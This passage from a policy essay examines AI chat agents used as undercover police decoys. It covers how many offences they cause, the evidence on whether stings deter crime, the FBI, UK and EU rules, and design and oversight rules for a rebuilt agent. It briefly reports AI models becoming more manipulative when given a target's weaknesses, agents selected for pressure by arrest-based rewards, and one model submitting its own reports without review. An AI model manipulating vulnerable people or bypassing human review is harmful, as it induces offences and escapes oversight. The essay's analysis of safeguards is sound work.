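Finally, after an arrest, investigators can look for evidence of earlier offences, such as old payments, messages to other buyers or previous exports in the insurer's access log. If they found such evidence for 50 of the 258 people in the first example, and all 50 would have gone on selling, the agent caused at most 208 of the offences. The true figure could be lower, because careful sellers leave few traces and some people would have made their first sale that year anyway. It could be higher than 208 if some of the 50 had stopped selling before the agent wrote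 to them.

Searches after arrest provide no information about people who refused, and police have no grounds to search a random sample of innocent people. Planting false records is a less intrusive way to estimate p for some offences. Hay mentions publishers who plant false entries in their business guides to catch anyone who copies them. An insurer could add invented customers to its database and count how many turn up for sale. This would give a rough rate of genuine leaks without tempting anybody, though it would miss private sales and could not always identify the clerk responsible.

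None of these methods is adequate alone, and some err high while others err low. A force that cannot estimate p or q precisely can still calculate the caused share for a range of plausible values. If the share exceeds half for most of them, the operation needs better grounds for suspicion before it needs a more precise estimate.

### Whether stings reduce crime

A police force might accept that its stings cause some offences if they prevent many others. The number of arrests is a poor measure of whether they do, because arrests mean something different for each of the two purposes Hay gives stings. More arrests are a sign of success if the aim is to identify offenders, but a sting that deterred people perfectly would produce none, because everyone would be too worried about traps to accept an offer. A count of 258 arrests cannot show that crime fell under either aim, since most of the people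 arrested may have posed no threat.

Arresting such people does little to deter real offenders either. In an example from McAdams, 100 people commit a crime each year and ordinary policing catches ten of them. A sting then catches three more, along with three people who would not have offended. Arrests rise by 60 per cent, from 10 to 16, but a real offender's risk of arrest rises only from 10 to 13 per cent. McAdams sees no reason to expect offenders to overestimate that risk, and criminals tend to be optimistic about their own chances. He does accept that publicity may briefly deter offenders when police first use a tactic.

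McAdams argues that police departments commonly judge detectives by their arrests, so without some outside limit a detective will prefer to make the more tempting offer. A dashboard that ranked conversational agents by the number of offences they reported would create the same incentive.

The evidence on whether stings reduce crime is discouraging. Newman's *Sting Operations* (2007) reviewed the research for American police forces. The guide's chapter on drawbacks, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Negative Features of Sting Operations*, reports that where researchers collected data, the targeted crime usually fell, but for three months to a year at best. Most studies that found longer benefits concerned operations that also used other measures, so the sting may not have caused those benefits.

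Some well-conducted studies found that stings increased the crime they targeted. Hay cites Langworthy's 1989 evaluation of a shop where police posed as buyers of stolen goods. The evaluation found signs that the shop had encouraged more thefts, which would have had real victims, unlike a sale of records to the police. At least one careful study, of two other projects, found no increase, so the effect probably depends on the crime and the place. The guide also describes studies in which people offered stolen goods in bars and similar places, and a remarkably high proportion of ordinary customers were willing to buy. When goods are cheap and easy to buy, q may be substantial.

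The guide's appendix, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analysis of Herman Goldstein Award for Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing Reports*, covers 27 police projects that used stings. Fifteen reported that crime fell and 12 that it did not, but 18 of the 27 gave no data on whether it had, and many treated arrests or convictions as proof of success. In the two largest groups, forces reported reductions in four of 11 projects against prostitution and five of six against car theft. The forces had entered these projects for an award, so they presumably chose work they were proud of.

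The most encouraging result comes from *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster et al., 2006), which compared the flow of new guns to criminals before and after stings and lawsuits in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana. According to the policing guide, the flow fell by 46 per cent in Chicago and stayed down for the 12 months of the study, but did not change in Gary. Chicago had publicised its stings heavily and followed them with lawsuits and licence suspensions, while Gary had less publicity and no targeted enforcement. This fits Hay's account of deterrence, though the study cannot separate the effect of the stings from that of the lawsuits. Gun dealers are also unusually easy to deter because they have a licence to lose and can expect to hear about cases against their competitors.

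Hay's account of deterrence also contains an argument against restraining undercover agents. If police never use a tactic, criminals can use it to prove they are genuine. Some departments once barred officers from proposing a deal, so experienced criminals waited for the other person to propose it. Similarly, if every police agent leaves after one refusal, criminals can safely deal with a broker who comes back.

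That is a real drawback, but Hay acknowledges that avoiding it means pressing people who would otherwise have stayed honest. The drawback also matters less when a force has good grounds for suspicion, because the gun shops and the sellers in the LURE study did not need much pressing.

Hay proposes that a sting is worthwhile if the number of offences it prevents, divided by the number of non-offenders it convicts, exceeds the harm of one such conviction divided by the harm of one offence. Suppose that convicting a person who would not have offended is as bad as five sales of records, and that courts convict everyone the agent reports. With p at 1 per cent and q at 2 per cent, the operation has to prevent more than 990 sales, or between 16 and 17 for each real seller it catches, to justify 198 such convictions. With p at 30 per cent, it has to prevent more than 700 sales, or about two for every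 five sellers caught.

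## Rules for the design and oversight of detecting agents

Before its agent writes to anyone, a police force decides whom to approach and how hard to press, and those two decisions largely determine whether the operation passes Hay's test. Courts examine them only after an arrest, and only if the defendant complains. In the United States, this review restrains the police even less because, as Stevenson notes, courts there do not treat entrapment as a constitutional violation and so still admit evidence of other crimes that it uncovers. Chiao, in *Policing Entrapment*, wants the Canadian Parliament to regulate undercover work in advance, and thinks judges could encourage this by insisting that operations have a basis in law.

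Some advance rules already exist, but officials wrote most of them for human officers.

### The FBI's four conditions

No act of Congress governs stings in the United States. According to PBS, they rest on guidelines that the Attorney General first drew up in 1976 and that the department has since revised several times. The 2002 version is the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*. It uses "inducement" loosely, apparently including an ordinary offer, and lets an official approve one only if he is satisfied that:

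- potential suspects will find it reasonably clear that the activity is illegal;
- the nature of the inducement is justifiable, given the kind of crime;
- there is a reasonable expectation that the offer will reveal illegal activity;
- either there are reasonable signs that the person commits such crimes or is likely to, or the set-up gives reason to believe that anyone drawn to it is predisposed.

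Only the FBI Director can waive the fourth condition, by finding in writing that a waiver is necessary to protect life or prevent other serious harm. The Department of Justice set the same four conditions in 1992, the year *Jacobson* was decided, but noted that the law did not require the fourth.

The first half of that condition would have protected Daniel, because a complaint about poor security is hardly a sign that he sells records. The second half offers less protection. In the earlier example of weakly suspected people, an official might well conclude that those who accepted the offer were predisposed, even though the agent had caused most of the offences.

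A committee of FBI officials and Justice Department lawyers must also review any plan for an operation in which the FBI expects to supply something essential to the crime that the suspect could not reasonably get elsewhere, such as a missile. It must review plans to investigate political or religious organisations as well, so this would include a plan to send an AI persona into a protest group.

The guidelines leave large gaps for AI agents. They bind the FBI and officers working with it, so they normally don't cover a county sheriff who hires a vendor. They also don't normally cover an FBI investigation that uses only informants. Software can't be an "undercover employee" because it isn't an employee. The natural reading is that the employee who runs the agent is the person using a false identity, but the details of the guidelines don't fit that reading well. A series of contacts usually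 becomes an "undercover operation", with a six-month limit, only after more than three substantive contacts. Many online messages can count as one contact, so Marta's whole first day with Daniel might count as a single contact.

Daniel could not enforce the guidelines anyway, because they give defendants no rights. The department's Inspector General can criticise violations, but PBS quotes Michael German, a former FBI undercover agent, calling such criticisms "only shaming devices".

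Still, the FBI seems to have followed these rules fairly well. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), found comparatively few breaches in undercover operations and many in the handling of informants. But an operation can cause offences even when it follows every procedure.

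### Is software a covert human source?

British law calls informers and undercover officers "covert human intelligence sources". The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022) counts a person as such a source if, for example, they form a relationship with someone for the hidden purpose of obtaining information. An authorising officer of a set rank must personally approve the work, after concluding that it is necessary and proportionate. The officer should be independent of the investigation where possible. The application must include facts that weaken the case for approval. When the source is an undercover police officer, the force should also notify the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees covert powers, within seven days.

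A conversational agent is not a person, so on a literal reading it cannot be a source. A better reading is that the officer who starts the agent is using it to form the relationship, as he might use letters. The code partly supports this. Under the code, anyone in a public authority who deals with people online under a hidden identity should consider whether he needs an authorisation, and if several people share one persona, the authorisation should identify each of them. But it is hard to argue that an officer has relationships with 5,000 people whose messages he has never read, and the Home Office could settle the matter with a one-sentence clarification.

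Even if the code covers the agent, a simple purchase may not count as a relationship. In one of the Home Office's examples, a child who just buys alcohol from a shopkeeper is probably not a source, but becomes one if the shopkeeper sells only to children he has come to trust. An agent that only made a plain offer might therefore need no authorisation, while Marta would. This focuses scrutiny on the riskier conversations, but a plain offer made to thousands of people can also cause offences. The lack of an authorisation does not by itself make the work unlawful.

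The code handles volunteers who prepare suspects for the police better than American entrapment law does. Under the code, a police force should consider authorising someone as a source if it knows he is cultivating a suspect on his own initiative and it intends to use the results.

None of this directly addresses caused offences. An officer can conclude that an operation is necessary, proportionate and no more intrusive than needed without estimating how many of its targets would not otherwise have offended. The Commissioner's office, which inspects the authorities that use these powers, has, however, noticed the problem of scale. IPCO (2025) announced that it would gather information at inspections on how AI might increase the number of people whom authorities can investigate. Its technology advisers have also published a framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool,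 which IPCO says can aid decisions but does not replace the legal test.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, materially distort their behaviour, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This nearly describes a manufactured offence, and the ban has no exception for the police.

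The law would be hard to use against police forces, however. A force could argue that lawful punishment is not the kind of harm the legislators had in mind. Daniel would also have to show what he would otherwise have done, a difficulty that entrapment law already has. And some effective messages, such as the planning questions in the petition experiments, are not obviously manipulative.

A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It might protect someone who is destitute, but probably not everyone who is behind with the rent. A third ban forbids predicting whether a person will offend based solely on a profile or their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Together, the ban and this exception sensibly limit how an agent's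 operators choose targets.

Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. The Act exempts systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. A police agent with such authority may therefore pose as Marta, but a charity or a group of predator hunters without it would probably have to build an agent that discloses it is an AI.

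The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to police systems from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk police uses include profiling people during an investigation and assessing their risk of offending. An agent that scores suspects, as Negobot did, would probably count as high-risk, while one that offers every forum member 9,000 dollars without scoring anyone might not, even though it would cause more offences.

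### Whom the agent approaches

The rule with the most support is to **act only on prior suspicion**. In the earlier calculation, approaching only people who had recently advertised records, instead of the whole forum, cut the share of offences the agent caused from 77 to 7 per cent, even though the agent sent the same messages. However, under this rule police miss sellers who leave no trace, including some of the most careful.

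AI can also defeat the rule by producing the suspicion itself. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI searches licence-plate records, labels vehicles suspicious because of their driving patterns and flags them for officers to stop. An undercover system could likewise label Daniel's post suspicious, and the file would then show that police had grounds before they wrote to him. So the grounds have to be something a person can check without the model, such as a dated post that offers records for sale. Software may find the post, but an officer should read it and write down which offence it suggests.

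The agent should also **let the target raise the offence**, as LURE did by opening with a vague question, because people reveal more about themselves by what they volunteer than by what they agree to. However, some experienced sellers wait for the buyer to name the goods, so the agent would miss them.

This rule can fail even when the agent obeys it. Chiao compares two Canadian terrorism cases. In *Abdelhaleem*, the accused pursued an informant about chemicals for truck bombs, ordered several tonnes and planned how to disguise the delivery. The court rejected his claim of entrapment. In *Nuttall*, the accused also proposed a terrorist plan to an undercover officer, but his ideas included seizing a nuclear submarine. The officer kept steering him back to pressure-cooker bombs and suggested a target and a time. The appeal court agreed that the police had manufactured the crime.

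A man can propose an offence that he would never have managed to commit. The agent should therefore leave the practical details to him as well, including the quantity, method and date. If his plan makes no sense, the agent should not improve it.

### After a refusal

A rule that the agent must **stop after a refusal** would have ended Daniel's case on the first day and Mayfield's before the informant's weeks of pressure. A limit on the number of messages is a poor replacement, since an agent can do a lot of persuading in five messages. Silence should count as a refusal, and the rule has to cover every persona the force runs. Otherwise another persona, such as Marta's colleague, could write to the same person the next morning.

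Under this rule, police would lose some real offenders, who often turn strangers down at first. They would also teach criminals that a buyer who asks again is genuine, as Hay warned about any tactic the police give up. The agent can reduce both problems by telling Daniel how to reach Marta and then waiting. A cautious seller who wants the money can write once he trusts her, and that is much better evidence than a sale after a fifth request. Syed, who asked the undercover officer for weapons every few days, would have been no harder to catch.

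Recognising a refusal is difficult. For example, "I was only complaining" is a refusal, while "Not for that price" is haggling. A model will misread some replies, so it should treat doubtful ones as refusals and pass them to an officer.

### Money, affection and need

An agent should **offer no unusual reward**. This rule does little to hinder detection, because overgenerous offers tend to scare off experienced criminals, as McAdams pointed out. The FBI's second condition has a similar aim but sets no standard. A force can set one by forbidding the agent to offer more than real brokers typically pay.

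Rare crimes, such as the attack planned in Newburgh, may have no typical price, in which case the agent can let the target name his own. But even an ordinary price can greatly tempt somebody who is about to lose his flat.

A ban on **appeals to affection or need** is meant to protect people who are vulnerable to them. *Sherman*, *Nuttall* and the week-long experiment in which volunteers did favours for an AI friend all support such a ban. In *Nuttall*, the police knew that the accused was poor and isolated and that a psychiatric nurse believed he was developmentally delayed. An officer still gave him spiritual guidance and steered him away from more moderate views.

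As the Home Office's shopkeeper example shows, the ban on making friends would keep agents from ever meeting some offenders, who deal only with people they trust. It is also hard to say where politeness ends. If Daniel mentions that his hours have been cut, a broker would seem odd to ignore it, but sympathising would already be a way of using it.

Keeping a target's weaknesses from the model is probably more reliable than forbidding it to use them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more manipulative when given a description of a person's weaknesses. A separate filter could remove mentions of debt, illness and loneliness from the conversation before the model writes anything about the deal. If a target seems confused, desperate or suicidal, the agent should stop and an officer should take over. A force can use a trained human officer for offenders who insist on friendship, but officers' time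 is too expensive to spend on thousands of people.

### Speed, length and reward

**Keeping to human speed and length** has the weakest case of the seven design rules, though it has almost no downside. The experiment with the slowed AI supports it only for opinions, and a slow agent can still make tempting offers to thousands of people at once.

Limiting the number of conversations an agent holds would help supervision more than limiting its typing speed. If each conversation runs to 2,000 words and an officer reads 200 words a minute, reading 5,000 of them would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A force that has one officer for the job and wants results within a month cannot supervise an agent that holds 5,000 conversations.

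The last design rule is **never to reward the agent for incriminating replies**. The shopping and policy experiments suggest that an AI's goal matters more than a ban on manipulation. Developers can instead reward an agent for asking its permitted question, understanding the answer and leaving when it should.

An agent like this may be worse at keeping wary offenders in conversation. The rule is also easy to break by accident. Suppose a force tries ten versions of Marta, keeps the two that produced the most arrests and repeats the process next year. This selects for pressure as effectively as giving a model rewards would. Vendors can do the same if their contracts depend on arrests. Operators should therefore choose between versions by how they behave in tests, including how they respond to a thousand simulated refusals.

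### Approval and records

Someone has to enforce these rules on the agent's operators. **A named officer** has to sign for the persona, the instructions, the price limit and the grounds for each approach, which rules out the plea of ignorance that failed in *Sherman*. A new model version should need a new signature, much as the FBI's committee reconsiders an operation that changes direction.

A suspect may lose interest while an application awaits approval. The FBI's guidelines therefore let the head of a field office permit up to 30 days of online contact in the meantime, as long as the employee records everything and stays within strict limits. A more serious worry is that a busy officer will sign applications without checking them. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* notes that its judges refused few applications to use the more intrusive powers,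 and takes this as a sign of careful preparation and rigorous review. That may be right, but judges who approved applications without scrutiny would also refuse few. Requiring the approving officer to read a sample of the agent's test conversations before signing would make careless approval less likely.

**Complete logs** would have filled the gaps in Cromitie's and Syed's cases. An AI agent's log should hold the messages and also the agent's instructions, the model version and settings, any message that a filter blocked, and every other persona that contacted the same person. An expert could then send the same model the same conversation a hundred times and see how often it tries again after the person refuses. The vendor has to keep that version available until the last appeal is over, which will cost money.

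A complete archive of the agent's chats is dangerous because it would hold private things that thousands of innocent people told the agent. This danger is a bigger problem than the expense of storage. A force could seal the conversations of people it does not report and delete them after a fixed period, keeping only the counts. Deletion would destroy some evidence about how the agent treats people who refuse, so auditors should sample the conversations before they are deleted.

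**Disclosure to the defence** would let Daniel's lawyer see the instructions Marta was given and the record of what the developers rewarded. Police will object that disclosure exposes personas they still use, and vendors will object that it gives away trade secrets. Judges already limit who may see sensitive evidence, and they could restrict this material to the lawyers and their experts. If a vendor refuses disclosure on those terms, police can use its product for analysis but should not let it talk to suspects.

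### The decision to report

**A separate reviewer** should decide what happens after a conversation, so that an agent cannot submit its own reports, as the Philadelphia model did. The people who run an agent are also poorly placed to judge it, since each report makes their operation look useful. The reviewer should have no stake in the number of reports and should be able to report the person, warn him or drop the matter.

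Review causes delay, which is dangerous if someone is planning an attack, so the agent needs an emergency route to a duty officer. Hindsight is harder to deal with, because a reviewer who knows that Daniel sent fifty rows will tend to read his earlier hesitation as a seller's caution. A force could reduce this by showing the reviewer the conversation in two parts. The reviewer would first read up to the message before the offence and record whether the agent should already have stopped, and only then learn what the person did.

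**Published counts of everyone approached** would supply the number missing for both Project Raphael and Sweetie. A useful table would show how many people were contacted, replied, refused, accepted and received a warning, and how many had evidence of earlier offences against them. Current reports don't include these figures. The FBI's review committee sends its superiors an annual summary of the types of operation it approved and rejected. IPCO publishes totals for all covert powers together, with just under 360,000 authorisations and 386 inspections in 2023. These totals don't show how many people were approached, because one authorisation may cover a single suspect or, with an AI agent, a whole forum.

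Police may fear that criminals will use the figures to work out where decoys are active. Publishing them a year late, and by type of offence instead of by website, would reveal little. Forces may also be tempted to make the share of offences caused by their decoys look smaller by counting angry talk as evidence of earlier offending, which is one reason not to let them check their own figures.

**Outside audit** of how human sources are handled has worked at least once. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, an inspection in 2022 found significant failings in how MI5, the British security service, had handled a source. IPCO demanded immediate changes, and MI5 then altered its policies and procedures, whereas the criticism that German described did not lead to action.

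Audits need money and access to secrets, usually come after the harm, and can turn into inspections of paperwork. With an AI agent, auditors can avoid the last problem by testing the product itself. They can pose as a clerk in debt, refuse twice and see what Marta does. No inspector could have done that with Hussain. Such access is more urgent because police are already using AI tools while rules are scarce. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports an academic study that found police and legal agencies there actively using at least 27 AI tools.

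### Warning people instead of testing them

Police and website owners can also try to prevent an offence without offering anyone the chance to commit it. In March 2022 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, launched a chatbot called reThink on Pornhub's UK site. It did so with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which works to prevent such abuse. When a user searched for a term linked to child abuse, the site showed no results and warned that the material was illegal. The chatbot then offered confidential help from Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's helpline.

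The chatbot never posed as a person, and it appeared only after a user had typed the term. It did not try to identify users or get them to do anything illegal, so it could hardly have induced a crime. A mistaken warning only briefly embarrassed an innocent user.

Researchers at the University of Tasmania published an evaluation of the chatbot in 2024. The site had displayed it 2.8 million times over about a year and a half, and searches for abuse material fell significantly during that period. In 82 per cent of the sessions with a warning, the user saw only one warning and did not appear to search for such material again. Users asked for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to the helpline's website 490 times. About 68 contacted the helpline by phone or chat.

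These results are promising but do not show how much the chatbot achieved, because the study had no randomly chosen group without it and the site also showed a written warning. Some users who stopped searching may have gone to another website or learned which words to avoid. Users rarely contacted the helpline directly, about once for every 41,000 displays. A site could get better evidence, without tempting anyone into wrongdoing, by showing the chatbot for a random half of the flagged searches and only the written warning for the rest.

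Warnings have a serious drawback, because they leave the offender free. A man who is abusing a child may close the warning and carry on, and police will have learned nothing about him. A sting is more suitable when police have specific grounds for suspicion, since it can identify someone who is harming others. If they have only a vague post or membership of a forum to go on, most of the people they test will be harmless, and a warning does those people little damage. Daniel's insurer could have told all its clerks that it logs every export and that brokers sometimes approach staff, which might have deterred both him and a real seller.

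### Marta, rebuilt

Suppose the police still want to investigate the trade on Daniel's forum and rebuild their agent to follow these rules. The new agent approaches only members who have offered customer records for sale in the past 30 days. It asks what records they have and how much they charge. An officer must approve any message if a seller could commit an offence by answering "yes" to it. The table shows whether this version meets each rule.

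| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior suspicion | An officer reads each advertisement and records the suspected offence | Met, if he really reads them |
| Target raises the offence | The agent names no goods, quantity or method | Met |
| Stop after a refusal | One refusal or 48 hours of silence ends contact by all personas | Met, apart from refusals the model misreads |
| No unusual reward | The seller names a price, and the agent pays no more than brokers typically do | Met, while the price data are recent |
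| No appeal to affection or need | A filter removes personal troubles, and an officer takes over if the person seems vulnerable | Partly met, since filters miss things |
| Human speed and length | At most 60 words per reply, at least 90 seconds apart, and 50 open conversations | Met |
| No reward for incriminating replies | The force scores only correct procedure | Partly met, as the developer trained the underlying model |
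| Named officer | A superintendent outside the investigation signs for each version | Met |
| Complete logs | Messages, instructions, settings, blocked drafts and linked personas | Met |
| Disclosure to the defence | The contract gives lawyers and their experts access | Partly met, unless the developer also opens its training records |
| Separate reviewer | A prosecutor with no arrest target reads each log in two parts | Met |
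| Published counts | Annual figures for everyone contacted, a year in arrears | Met |
| Outside audit | Inspectors test the live version without notice | Met, if the law or the contract lets them in |

Daniel advertised nothing, so this agent would write to him only if a filter mistook his post for an advertisement and the officer missed the error. It would then ask what he had for sale and what it cost. Daniel would answer that he was only complaining, and the conversation would end there.

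The new rules would also let some sellers go. In the earlier group of 10,000 people, 30 per cent would have sold records anyway. The old agent caught 60 per cent of those sellers and led 2 per cent of the others into selling. Suppose the new rules cut these figures to 45 and 0.5 per cent, which are guesses that a force would have to replace with its own estimates. The agent then catches 1,350 sellers instead of 1,800 and causes 35 offences instead of 140, so the share of detected offences that it caused falls from 7 to 2.5 per cent. The police miss 450 more sellers, and 105 people who would not have offended on their own avoid a criminal record, which is about four sellers missed for each person spared. Some of the 450 will advertise again, and the police can then approach them on fresh grounds.
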